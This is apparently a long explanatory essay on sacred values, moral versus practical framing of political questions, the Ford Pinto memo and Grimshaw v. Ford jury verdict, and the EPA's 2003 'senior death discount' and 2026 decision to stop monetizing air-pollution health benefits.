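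If payment and punishment both fail, people's own community may have more influence. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, scanned the brains of 30 men in and around Barcelona who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the militant group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. The men rated their willingness to fight and die for various values, then saw invented average ratings that they believed came from the city's Pakistani community. Brain regions that earlier research had linked to weighing costs were less active when the men rated their sacred values than when they rated other values. In men who were sensitive to peer influence, one of these regions became active when they saw that their peers were supposedly less willing to fight. Hamid and colleagues conclude that peers may be able to soften how people defend a sacred value, even if the value itself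 stays the same. This is an early result from a small group, and a changed rating in a laboratory doesn't show that someone would change a decision to fight.

### How a practical question becomes a moral one

Most political questions are not sacred to begin with. People can often see the same action as either a practical or a moral matter, and *The Importance of Moral Construal* (Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues, 2012) tested what happens when they switch. In the first experiment, 44 students considered 104 actions, such as recycling, studying and shoplifting. They rated a random half by how morally right or wrong it would be for them to do each one, and the other half by how good or bad it would be for them personally. After each rating, they said how many other people should do the same, from nobody to everybody.

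The students gave moral ratings faster than practical ones (3.6 seconds against 3.9), and after a moral rating they decided faster what everyone else should do (1.25 seconds against 1.44). Their view of what others should do also followed their moral ratings more closely than their practical ones. Moral ratings were slightly more extreme too, though in this experiment the difference was only marginally significant. The words "right" and "wrong" on the scale might have encouraged strong answers, but a second experiment, with 66 students, gave similar results without them.

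These effects are small, but they appeared even for actions people considered morally neutral, and students switched between the two ways of judging every 13 actions without difficulty. So an advocate may not need to change a judge's beliefs about an action. Asking whether the action is right instead of whether it would work may be enough, since the judge is then likely to answer a little more quickly and to apply the answer to everyone. This is an extrapolation, because the students were rating their own possible actions and nobody was arguing with them.

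In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) tried to turn people against new technologies in three experiments, with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults. The first was about crime surveillance, and the other two were about hiring algorithms. Some participants read a moral argument, for example that the hiring algorithm was biased and harmful. Others read a practical argument that the technology was expensive and inefficient, and a control group read a neutral description.

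The moral and practical arguments were about equally persuasive. In the first two experiments, each reduced support by slightly less than half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), and in the third the reductions were 0.78 and 0.67 of a standard deviation. But moral arguments raised people's moral conviction, meaning how far they said their position rested on their core moral beliefs and sense of right and wrong, by 0.16 to 0.55 of a standard deviation. Practical arguments lowered it by 0.10 to 0.20, although the smallest of these reductions could have been chance.

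In the third experiment, Kodapanakkal and colleagues also measured willingness to compromise. People who had read the moral argument were somewhat more inclined to support a mayoral candidate who refused to negotiate over the algorithm. Participants also played a game for real money, each paired with someone of the opposite opinion. Each player chose one of six policies, from full use of the algorithm to none, and the pair made a deal only if both chose the same one. Those who had read the moral argument offered their opponent a share of the payoff 0.16 standard deviations smaller than the control group did. The practical argument made people no more willing to compromise than the neutral description had.

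These effects on compromise are modest, and they come from a single short text about a technology on which few people had settled views. The moral argument also gave people new information. Learning that a hiring algorithm discriminates is a good reason to see it as a moral issue, so the experiment doesn't show that moral arguments are a trick.

If moral and practical arguments persuade equally well, a debater who only needs to win today's debate loses nothing by choosing the moral one, but the people who later have to negotiate a settlement face a less flexible audience. Whether moral arguments generally persuade better is unsettled. *Framing Morality*, a systematic review of experiments, reports that non-moral appeals often did as well or better, and that moral appeals sometimes backfired with audiences who were already resistant.

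Moral reframing instead uses moral argument to win people over, by defending a policy in terms of values they already hold. For example, a speaker might describe same-sex couples to conservatives as proud and patriotic Americans. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) found that students who had taken an online course called Perspectives became more accurate at rewriting messages in this way over a semester. However, the experiments on surveillance and hiring suggest that a reframed argument might persuade people while also leaving them more certain that the issue is a matter of right and wrong.

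### What voters do to politicians who compromise

Ryan (2017), in *No Compromise*, reports three studies in which people who saw an issue in moral terms opposed compromises on it, punished politicians who made them, and gave up material gains. The pattern held for economic issues as well as for those usually called moral.

In late 2012 he surveyed 217 students and 472 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, about five issues, including same-sex marriage, collective bargaining and the future shortfall in Social Security. Respondents first chose between a liberal and a conservative solution, such as higher taxes or lower pensions. Later, without warning, he asked them to judge a compromise that combined the two. People whose position rested on moral conviction liked the compromise less than others did, even others who held equally extreme views and thought the issue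 equally important. Having a personal stake in the outcome made almost no difference.

These surveys can't show that moral conviction caused the resistance, since people who dislike compromise may be more likely to call their views moral. The experiments on surveillance and hiring help with this problem because the researchers decided who read the moral argument.

People also disagree about which issues are moral. Ryan's analysis of a 2012 national survey of 1,314 Americans found that, of ten issues, people's positions on education were the most closely tied to their moral beliefs, and that health care ranked above abortion. The budget deficit ranked last, but the gap between it and education was smaller than the differences among people on any single issue. If a politician offers a compromise on school funding, some voters may therefore see it as a routine tradeoff and others as a taboo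 one.

Tetlock found a similar penalty in a study of politicians on abortion. Those who admitted that the issue involved a tradeoff lost trust on their own side and gained little from the other. This is surprising at first, because readers of the story about Robert respected him for hesitating over a tragic choice, and abortion looks like a tragic choice too. According to Scientific American, many people on one side consider a woman's right to choose sacred, and many on the other consider the fetus's right to life sacred.

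The likely explanation is that committed supporters recognize only one of the two values. To someone who thinks that only the woman's freedom is at stake, a politician who weighs it against something else seems willing to give it up. Opponents still think the politician votes the wrong way. A politician who expects both reactions has good reason to deny that any tradeoff exists, and voters then hear less about the considerations on the other side.

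### Whether refusing to trade is a fault

Sloman thinks the main danger of sacred values is that people who frame an issue in terms of them focus on whether an action is right in itself and lose sight of its consequences. A policy that expresses the right value can then keep its supporters even if it fails. Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) reach a similar view in their research review, *The Problem with Morality*. They blame moral conviction for political polarization and for part of the public's rejection of science and technology.

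The Iranian survey offers some support. Participants generally expected sanctions to hurt ordinary people more than the government or the Revolutionary Guard. But those who held the nuclear programme sacred expected the sanctions to do more harm to the countries imposing them than to the Guard. They may have been right, but this belief is convenient for anyone who has already ruled out giving way.

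Defenders of sacred values reply that refusing to trade protects people from being bought off. If others know that a group would give up its land for enough money, richer and stronger parties will keep making offers, and they can wait until the group is desperate. A group that will not sell at any price has less to fear from this. Refugees who reject a billion dollars a year may be judging correctly that the money could stop and that a right they have signed away is hard to recover.

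Using a value for gain can also weaken it. *Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values* (Ruttan and Nordgren, 2021) reports seven studies with 2,785 participants, in which people who saw others use a value such as patriotism or environmental protection out of self-interest came to regard it as less sacred. Anger at a price may therefore be useful if it keeps people from getting used to the idea that the value is for sale. But a value that loses its sacredness may also become easier to discuss, which Sloman would presumably consider a gain.

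The peace deals suggest that the two sides are partly arguing about different things. Absolutists refused money but softened when their opponents gave up something of comparable meaning, so holding a sacred value did not stop them from bargaining. Sloman's criticism applies better when a group refuses every kind of exchange, or when most of the harm from its refusal falls on other people.

Baron and Leshner warn that some negotiators only pretend that a value is sacred. Raising the offer is an unreliable way to expose them. A bluffer should welcome a larger sum, whereas the absolutists in these surveys grew angrier, but a good bluffer will pretend to be insulted until the price is high enough.

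## The Ford Pinto memo: juries, priced lives and courtroom rules on inflammatory argument

No car maker can prevent every death, so each has to decide how much to spend on safety. If someone dies and the family sues, jurors may learn how the company decided. The best-known American example involves the Ford Pinto, a cheap small car of the 1970s. In a memo, Ford employees compared the cost of a safety improvement with a dollar value for the deaths it would prevent.

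### The fire and the verdict

On May 28, 1972, Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto on a California freeway with a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. The car stalled in the middle lane, and a larger Ford hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The Pinto caught fire on impact. Gray died of her injuries a few days later. Grimshaw survived with severe burns on his face and entire body.

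Grimshaw and Gray's family sued Ford. The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) sets out the evidence, resolving conflicts in favour of the side that won at trial, as appeal courts do. Ford wanted a car weighing no more than 2,000 pounds and costing no more than $2,000. The styling required the fuel tank to sit behind the rear axle, where only 9 or 10 inches of space could absorb a crash and exposed bolts could puncture the tank. In Ford's tests, tanks leaked in impacts at 21 miles per hour, but reinforced prototypes held. Most of the remedies cost less than $10 per car. A $15.30 package of fixes would have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car as large as the one that hit Gray's.

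Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers knew about the danger and went ahead to save money. After a six-month trial, the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.8 million in compensatory damages for his losses and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the wrongdoer and deter others. The trial judge ruled that Grimshaw must accept $3.5 million in punitive damages or face a new trial. The Court of Appeal upheld the smaller sum in 1981. It was about 0.05 percent of Ford's net worth of $7.7 billion (the opinion gives .005 percent, an arithmetic error).

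### The arithmetic

Most people know the case through Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), a magazine article that appeared some months before the verdict and included the story of a woman and a boy whose Pinto burst into flames after a collision. Mother Jones (1977) also printed the calculation from the Ford memo:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
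| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the improvement | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

The cost was almost three times the benefit, so on these figures the improvement was not worth making. The result depends heavily on the value assigned to each death. With the other figures unchanged, the improvement would break even at about $689,000 per death.

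A teaching handout from the Australian business school AGSM lists some components of the $200,000, including $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering and $900 for the funeral. Most of the rest was for the victim's lost future work. The value of a statistical life, which is based on what people pay for safety, is usually much higher. The memo was therefore open to the ordinary objection that its price for a death was too low, but the popular objection was that Ford had put a price on death at all.

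### What the memo was for, and what the jury saw

According to the popular story, Ford calculated that compensating burned customers would be cheaper than spending $11 on each Pinto. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, a 1991 article by the law professor Gary Schwartz, challenged this story. Overlawyered's *About auto litigation* (1999), an essay on a website critical of lawsuits, summarizes his findings. The memo concerned rollovers in American cars generally, whereas Gray's Pinto had been hit from behind. It did not cover what Ford might have to pay in court. Ford wrote it for federal regulators, who used a value for human life in their own decisions, and took the figure from their documents. The trade publication WardsAuto gives a similar account of Schwartz's article.

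Both summaries come from sources sympathetic to car makers, but the calculation supports two of the points. The heading Mother Jones printed above it refers to a rollover test, and the 12.5 million vehicles in the calculation include 1.5 million light trucks.

The Grimshaw jurors apparently never saw the memo, which the judge had excluded. On appeal, Ford complained that a lawyer for Grimshaw had nonetheless told them there was "plenty of documentation" of the company's cost-benefit analyses. The Court of Appeal replied that other documents showed Ford delaying safety features because of cost, and that Copp had testified that the company balanced "life and limb" against savings and profits.

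The main document the jurors did see was a 1971 Ford report on proposed federal fuel-system standards. It recommended waiting until 1976 to add a protective layer around the tank, or a bladder inside it, at $4 to $8 per car. The opinion gives the saving from this delay as $20.9 million in one place and, quoting the report, as $10.9 million in another. The passages it quotes put no price on a life. They also include a point in Ford's favour, since the engineers hoped further tests would show that a stronger rear structure was enough.

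Schwartz's correction clears Ford of the worst reading of the memo but doesn't settle whether the jurors were right to be angry. They had evidence that managers knew the tank could rupture at low speed and postponed an inexpensive fix. Schwartz also concluded that the Pinto's overall safety record was typical of its time and class, though a car with an average record can still be unusually weak in one kind of crash.

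The simpler version of the story has lasted. More than twenty years later, MacCoun's review of jury research, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, still stated that Ford had decided against an $11 alteration to each Pinto. The publicity also affected the criminal case that Indiana prosecutors brought against Ford after three young women burned to death in a Pinto there in 1978. According to the law professor Richard Epstein, passions ran high before the trial, and the court moved it some fifty miles because of the danger of local prejudice. The jury acquitted Ford.

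### Do jurors punish a company for doing the sums?

The Pinto trial can't show how much the talk of balancing lives against profits contributed to the $125 million award, because the jurors also saw photographs of Grimshaw's burns and heard about the crash tests. An experiment can change the company's analysis and keep the rest of the case the same. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a description of a car accident, varying whether and how the company had analysed the risk beforehand.

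Viscusi reports that systematic analysis made punitive awards more frequent or, in a more cautious statement of the result, that even a sound analysis made them no less likely. An economist might expect a careful analysis to protect the company, since it shows that someone considered the danger and had a reason for the decision. Companies that placed a higher value on life fared even worse, because jurors used the figure as an anchor, a starting number that pulls later estimates toward it. If the company had valued a life at several million dollars, jurors seem to have felt that the punishment had to be at least in that range.

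At the Pinto memo's value of $200,000 per death, the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than about $4 per vehicle. A company that valued each death at $3 million would spend up to about $44. It would build safer cars but still reject some improvements, perhaps one costing $60. If a customer burned to death for lack of that improvement, jurors would hear the $3 million figure and, on Viscusi's evidence, award more than they would against a company that had used $200,000.

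A company that expects this has an incentive to use a low value for a life, to keep its reasoning out of writing, or to avoid analysing the risk at all. Each makes the company more likely to miss a worthwhile improvement. Participants in the hospital experiment likewise thought worse of Robert for deliberating over the money.

Viscusi connects his results to a 1999 verdict in which a Los Angeles jury imposed $4.8 billion in punitive damages on General Motors over severe burns to people in a Chevrolet Malibu. He attributes the award partly to the company's own analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes. In another experiment, reported in *Punitive Damages* (2002), he again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost. The size of the awards depended on how the analysis was presented at trial, so defence lawyers may be able to reduce awards by changing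 the presentation. But when he gave mock jurors model instructions designed to produce economically efficient damages, they either would not or could not follow them.

The participants answered a survey about a short description, without spending months in court, hearing both sides' witnesses or deliberating with eleven others. The wider argument for limiting juries' power over punitive damages is also disputed. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, criticizes a related study in which Hastie and Viscusi attributed jurors' mistakes largely to hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an accident that it was more predictable than it seemed beforehand.

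There is also a reasonable case for the jurors. A company that has estimated the number of deaths and sells the product anyway knows about a danger that a careless company has overlooked. California allowed punitive damages for "conscious disregard" of a probable injury, and such an estimate is good evidence that the disregard was conscious. The Court of Appeal added that without punitive damages a manufacturer may find it cheaper to pay its victims than to fix the defect. Ford also kept the money it saved, unlike a regulator who rejects a safety rule as too expensive.

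This argument supports punishing a company for a bad decision, but not punishing it more for using a higher value on life, since a company that does so is taking its customers' deaths more seriously. Companies would also still have a reason not to look for dangers, unless courts punished deliberate ignorance as severely as knowledge.

Manufacturers cannot realistically refuse to weigh safety against cost, because the law often requires the comparison. Two weeks before the Grimshaw jury began its deliberations, the California Supreme Court approved a test under which a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Jurors applying that test may consider how likely and how serious the harm is, and what a safer design would cost. Once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were greater. A company would struggle to prove this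 without a cost-benefit analysis, and if it had one, it would have to show it to the jury. The Grimshaw jurors used a different test, which asked whether the car was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

### Keeping inflammatory material from jurors

American courts try to limit the effect of inflammatory material. The judge can exclude it or tell the jurors to ignore it, and the other side can object to it.

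Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its value as proof. California has a similar rule, which governed the Grimshaw trial. The prejudice must be unfair because all good evidence harms the side it is used against. A document that prices a life is hard to judge under these rules because it can prove that a company knew people would die, which the jury needs to decide, but can also make jurors too angry to consider anything else.

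A judge can also exclude evidence that might have calmed the jury. Ford offered accident statistics from the State of Washington to show that Pintos were no more likely than other cars to cause injury or death by fire. The judge excluded them as unfairly prejudicial and of little value, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The statistics covered only a few Pinto fires, relied on unreliable field reports, and mixed early Pintos with models Ford had modified from 1973 onward. These are good reasons, but the jurors had to judge the danger knowing little about how often other cars burned. Overlawyered complains that in the Malibu case General Motors could not tell jurors that the other driver was drunk and had gone to prison over the crash.

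Exclusion works only for material the judge knows about in advance. The most emotional language often comes in the lawyers' closing speeches, and the other side has to object to it. One closing speech for Grimshaw fills 100 pages of the transcript, and Ford's lawyers did not interrupt it once. Ford later complained that Grimshaw's side had described executives meeting in the "glass house", a nickname for Ford's headquarters, and approving a tank that they knew would kill many people. The Court of Appeal held that the evidence supported this description, and that Ford could not raise such complaints on appeal if a prompt objection and a warning to the jury would have cured the harm.

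Lawyers can have good reasons not to object to an inflammatory remark. An objection draws attention to the remark, and a lawyer who objects to talk of deaths may look indifferent to them. The rule that lawyers must generally object at trial to challenge a remark on appeal makes sense only if warning the jury to disregard it works.

Early in the trial, a lawyer for Gray's family asked a highway patrol officer whether he had ever seen a Pinto burn after a collision with a larger car. Ford objected, and the judge told the jurors to disregard the question. The Court of Appeal assumed that this instruction worked and concluded that the question could not have affected the verdict.

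Experiments give less reason for confidence. In mock trials that Dale Broeder described in *The University of Chicago Jury Project* (1959), juries heard a recorded car-accident case. They awarded an average of $33,000 when the defendant said he had no insurance and $37,000 when he said he was insured. When the judge also told them to disregard the insurance, the average rose to $46,000. The project used few juries, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the instruction evidently did not make jurors disregard the insurance.

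Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies with a total of 8,474 participants in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*. Inadmissible evidence still shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, even after the judge told jurors to ignore it. Jurors seemed more willing to comply when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

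The kind of explanation a judge gives probably matters too. Kassin and Sommers (1997) gave mock jurors a murder case in which the judge ruled out a recorded confession, either because it was barely audible or because the police had obtained it illegally. Jurors set aside the inaudible recording much more readily. They seem to keep using evidence they think is true, even when a judge rules it out. A juror who believes that a company's price for a life reveals its real character will therefore find that price hard to ignore. A judge might do better to explain that regulators use such figures too, which changes what the price seems to prove about the company.

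### Professional judges and checklists

Moving the decision from jurors to a judge might help. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi compared state judges with almost 500 jury-eligible citizens and found that the judges made fewer errors about risk and damages and were less inclined to expect products to be risk-free.

But judges make intuitive errors too. In *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 252 Florida trial judges a three-question test. Each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think first that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. On average, the judges answered 1.23 of the three questions correctly. A judge has usually read an inflammatory document before ruling on whether to exclude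 it, and in earlier experiments the same researchers found that judges often failed to ignore inadmissible information, such as a conversation protected by lawyer-client privilege.

Guthrie and colleagues suggest giving judges more time, asking them to write down their reasons more often, and providing checklists or lists of factors that they must consider before deciding. A checklist can make a judge consider what the company knew, how likely the harm was and what a safer design would have cost before settling on a first impression, though the judge must still decide how much a life is worth and how angry to be. The researchers tested judges for errors but did not test whether checklists reduce them.

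The trial judge in Grimshaw's case had a similar list of questions when he reviewed the $125 million award. California law required him to ask whether the sum was so large that it suggested passion and prejudice, whether it was reasonable in relation to Ford's assets, and whether it was reasonable in relation to the compensatory damages. He found a possible rational basis for the award in the 1971 report, and he did not think it out of proportion to Ford's wealth. But it was 44 times the compensatory damages, and that ratio, together with the size of the gap, persuaded him to reduce it. If he had only had to ask the first two questions, he might have let a much larger award stand.

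## The value of an older life: the senior death discount of 2003 and the EPA's change of 2026

The price that Ford's employees put on a life came from federal regulators. Regulators decide how much an industry must spend to prevent deaths, so they have to compare deaths with money in public. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has twice caused an outcry over such comparisons, in 2003 for valuing older people's lives below younger people's and in 2026 for no longer putting a dollar value on deaths from two common air pollutants.

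### How the EPA priced an avoided death

President Reagan ordered federal agencies in 1981 to consider the costs and benefits of major regulations. For a rule on air pollution, EPA staff estimate how much cleaner the air would become, then use health studies to estimate how many fewer people would die each year. They multiply that number by the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death.

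The 2003 dispute concerned Clear Skies, a proposal by President George W. Bush to cut power plants' emissions of sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and mercury by about 70 percent. In a technical addendum of September 2002, the EPA estimated that the proposal would prevent nearly 12,000 deaths in 2020. It valued each death at about $6.1 million, regardless of the person's age, health or income. That figure was the average result of 26 studies, most of which compared the wages of safer and more dangerous jobs. Five were surveys of what people would pay for safety. The EPA estimated benefits of $96 billion in 2020, including $89 billion for avoided deaths, and a cost of $6.5 billion.

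The EPA also published an alternative estimate, which John Graham, the head of the White House office that reviews new regulations, had reportedly urged. It changed several assumptions at once:

| Clear Skies in 2020 | Base estimate | Alternative estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths it counts | From years of breathing polluted air | Only those soon after a rise in pollution |
| Deaths avoided | 11,900 | 7,200 |
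| Starting value of a life | $6.1 million | $3.7 million, or $2.3 million over 70 |
| Years of life lost | Not considered | 5 in most cases |
| Total benefits | $96 billion | $14.1 billion |

The $2.3 million figure is 37 percent below $3.7 million, and this gap became the scandal. But the EPA converted each figure into a value per year of life instead of multiplying it by the number of deaths. It spread the $3.7 million over the 35 years that a 40-year-old might expect to live, and the $2.3 million over 10 years for an older person. After allowing for interest, this made a year worth $163,000 for the younger person and $258,000 for the older one. Since the EPA assumed that pollution usually shortened either life by five years, the older person's death counted for more. In 2010, a typical death at 65 or over would count for $1.4 million and one at a younger age for $0.88 million.

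The discount still lowered the value assigned to older people's deaths. Without it, and with nothing else changed, that value would have been about 1.6 times as high, and the alternative estimate would have been roughly $19 billion instead of $14.1 billion.

The other changes caused most of the gap between the two estimates. Leaving out deaths from long exposure cut the number of deaths counted by about 40 percent. The average value assigned to each death fell by more than 80 percent, and the largest part of that fall came from assuming that most victims lose only five years of life.

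### The protest

In spring 2003 the EPA was holding "listening sessions" for older Americans around the country. One at UCLA became a forum for attacking Graham's views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. Critics called the policy the "senior death discount". *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors*, a statement on the website of a Senate committee, called the policy a "cynical tool" and demanded that seniors learn "precisely how much they are worth to this Administration".

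On May 7, Christie Whitman, the EPA's administrator, backed down. She told a meeting in Baltimore that the agency would "not, I repeat, not" adjust its analysis for age when it made decisions, and that it never had, Seelye and Tierney (2003) reported in *E.P.A. Drops Age-Based Cost Studies*. Trent Duffy, a spokesman for the White House budget office, said that nobody should question the administration's commitment to human life, and cited its support for prenatal care and its opposition to euthanasia in Oregon. He was defending the officials' character, which the slogan had attacked, with examples unrelated to air pollution.

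Clear Skies would have passed a cost-benefit test on either estimate, since even the lower benefit estimate of $14.1 billion was more than twice the $6.5 billion cost, but critics also warned that other rules might not. Carol Browner, who had run the EPA under President Clinton, said that the life-expectancy method and other cautious assumptions would cut the benefits of one air pollution rule from $77 billion to $8 billion. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, warned in *Cheapening the Value Of Life* that the mere presence of a low estimate would be a "convenient hook" for lawsuits and legislation against environmental rules.

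*Cost of Living* (2003), an unsympathetic piece in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, mocked the "pleasing bromide" that life is priceless. The EPA's usual method would hardly have satisfied anyone who believed this, because it also put a price on every life.

### Whether willingness to pay falls with age

Economists have reasons to expect older people to value safety either less or more than younger people do. An older person has fewer years to gain from a safety measure, and may pay less for it. But many older people have savings to spend on their health and face higher risks to begin with, so each remaining year may be worth more to them.

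The 37 percent came from surveys in Britain by the economist Michael Jones-Lee. His results published in 1989 implied that a 70-year-old would pay 0.63 times as much as a 40-year-old for the same reduction in risk, while those published in 1993 implied 0.92 times. The EPA gave both numbers in its addendum and said it chose 0.63 "to show the maximum impact of the age adjustment". A survey by Krupnick and colleagues had found a significant difference only between people over and under 70. A report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that willingness to pay eventually declines with age, and recommended that agencies report the lives they save by age group.

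So the evidence supported some decline but not a reliable figure for it. The choice of figure can decide whether a rule passes. Suppose that a rule prevents 1,000 deaths, 800 of them among people over 70, and that the value of a statistical life is $11.7 million. With one value for everyone, the benefits are:

1,000 × $11.7 million = $11.7 billion

With the discount, they fall to:

(800 × 0.63 × $11.7 million) + (200 × $11.7 million) = $8.2 billion

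If the rule costs $10 billion, it passes without the discount and fails with it. With the 1993 figure of 0.92, the benefits are just under $11 billion and the rule passes. Any discount above about 18 percent would make it fail.

This evidence played little part in the protests, but it affected the outcome. Graham told Seelye and Tierney that the calculation rested on an old study. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors*, he acknowledged in a May 30 memo to all agencies that recent data did not support the practice. Whitman said that the EPA's scientific experts had never reviewed the method, according to a press report that Global Action on Aging reproduced. The protesters had therefore attacked a poorly supported number, but most of them objected to any lower value for the old and would presumably have objected to a well-supported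 one too.

That objection is stronger than it may sound to an economist. The EPA did not value the deaths of richer people more highly, even though they can pay more for safety. Since it already treated citizens equally despite differences in willingness to pay, it needed a special reason to treat age differently. Graham's reason was that years of life matter as well as the number of lives. He said that counting years could strengthen the case for measures that protect children, and could distinguish a rule that gives older people five or ten more years from one that gives them a single year. One can accept this and still reject the discount, because counting years already takes age into account.

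Graham kept the life-expectancy method, and the EPA kept its alternative estimate. EPA's *Technical Addendum* (2003), published that September for a revised Clear Skies bill, dropped the age discount, but its alternative estimate still put the benefits in 2020 at $23 billion, against $113 billion in the base estimate. It now valued a year of life at $434,000 for people over 65 and $172,000 for younger people. Because the EPA still assumed that people in both groups usually lost five years, an older person's death counted for about two and a half times as much as a younger person's. The protest had moved the alternative estimate further from equal treatment, in favour of the old, and had left its largest cuts to the benefits in place. NRDC complained that the age discount survived in a "sensitivity" analysis at the end of the EPA's study of a rule on off-road diesel engines.

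Regulators can also reduce a rule's estimated benefits without singling out any group, by lowering the value of a statistical life for everyone. According to the EPA's guidelines for economic analysis (2010), its air office used a different value from the rest of the agency between 2004 and 2008. The office derived it from a limited selection of studies, with a range of $1 million to $10 million.

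### The EPA stops pricing the benefits

In January 2026, under President Trump, the EPA issued a rule on nitrogen oxide emissions from new gas-burning turbines, which power plants and factories use. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone and fine particles (PM2.5) small enough to harm the lungs and heart. In its economic analysis of the rule, the EPA (2026) said it would no longer put a dollar value on the benefits of reducing ozone or PM2.5 "until the Agency is confident enough in the modeling".

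The EPA argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". Staff had often used an average value for each ton of pollution removed, although a ton does more harm near a city than in open country, and the harm also varies with the weather and local air chemistry. The agency also doubted whether it should count benefits in places where the air already meets the national standard.

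The EPA still estimated costs in dollars. It estimated that stricter limits for some turbines would cost their owners $19.4 million between 2025 and 2032, and that looser limits for certain large, efficient turbines would save $53 million to $106 million, mostly in fuel, over each turbine's 30-year life. It reported the extra nitrogen oxides from these large turbines only in tons per year, and only up to 2032.

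This rule would probably have had small health effects. The EPA's yearly figures to 2032 add up to a net change of between 765 tons less nitrogen oxide and 220 tons more. The method matters more for larger rules. When the EPA tightened the national standard for fine particles in 2024, under President Biden, it estimated that this would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. The Trump administration was already trying to abandon that standard.

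### Whether the EPA now values life at zero

The economist Kip Viscusi, who had found that mock jurors punish companies for pricing lives, objected to the EPA's use of a zero value for expected lives saved. In a news report carried by the insurance site Carrier Management, he called it "unprecedented" and predicted that it would "undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulations", because most of the deaths that recent EPA rules prevent are from air pollution. John Walke of NRDC called the change "reckless, dangerous, and illegal".

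According to the Vox journalist Umair Irfan, EPA administrator Lee Zeldin responded by calling the reporting "another dishonest, fake news claim" and said that the agency still considers lives saved when it sets limits. EPA spokeswoman Brigit Hirsch told reporters that "not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact".

Hirsch is right that an agency can weigh a benefit without pricing it. Jeffrey Holmstead, a lawyer who led the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, makes the same point in WBHM's public radio report *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*. He says some EPA rules on hazardous pollutants already describe health benefits without a dollar value, and no court has required the agency to weigh costs and benefits in a particular way. But he also says nobody can do a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis without trying to put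 a dollar value on both the costs and the benefits.

How the EPA considered lives saved in the turbine rule is harder to see. The analysis describes asthma, heart disease and premature death in general terms and estimates the tons of pollution, but it doesn't estimate the number of deaths. Readers therefore can't compare lives saved with the rule's cost, even if they don't want to put a dollar value on those lives. "Zero" is close to accurate as a description of what goes into the calculation, though it is unfair to what officials believe.

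Industry's case is partly about uncertainty. In 2018 an official of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that the EPA should be more open about it, particularly in estimates of health benefits, according to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026). Business groups also object that the EPA has used the benefits of reducing fine particles to justify limits on other pollutants, such as mercury and lead, according to Holmstead's law firm, Bracewell (2026). If most of the benefit of a mercury rule comes from removing fine particles, they can reasonably ask whether the mercury limit alone is worth its cost. A regulator can reply that the lives saved by cleaner air count equally whichever pollutant the rule names.

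In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future answer the EPA's arguments one by one. They point out that the agency has published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that it still publishes cost estimates, which are uncertain too. They also say that the national standard for fine particles is a policy choice and does not mark a level below which the air is harmless, since most experts find that the risk of death keeps falling as the concentration of particles falls.

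The objections about averages have some force, especially for a small rule whose effect depends on where companies build a few turbines. But uncertainty is a reason to publish a range, and a wide range can still show whether a rule's benefits exceed its cost. The two estimates of Clear Skies' benefits in 2002 differed almost sevenfold, and both exceeded the cost.

The turbine rule took effect on March 16, 2026. The Environmental Defense Fund and three other groups, including NRDC, petitioned the EPA to reconsider and strengthen it. The EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), a notice from the middle of the year, corrected technical and typographical errors in the rule's text. According to the law professor Richard Revesz, in WBHM's report, the agency also left benefits out of its proposal to roll back vehicle emission standards, omitting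 the possible savings to drivers who switch to electric cars and the benefits of lower greenhouse gas emissions.

### A price and a missing price

Environmental groups opposed the EPA both times, in 2003 over a lower monetary value for older people's lives and in 2026 over the removal of a monetary value. NRDC could hold one consistent position, that the EPA should count every avoided death at full value, regardless of who dies. An opponent could call the objections opportunistic, since a low value and a missing value both make strict rules look worse.

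The 2003 slogan appealed to the taboo against pricing lives, even though most of the organizations behind it relied on such prices to defend clean-air rules. This was risky for them, because someone who learned from the protest that decent governments don't price lives might well have welcomed the EPA's announcement of 2026. The agency gave only technical reasons, but officials had seen from the protest that publishing a price could harm them politically.

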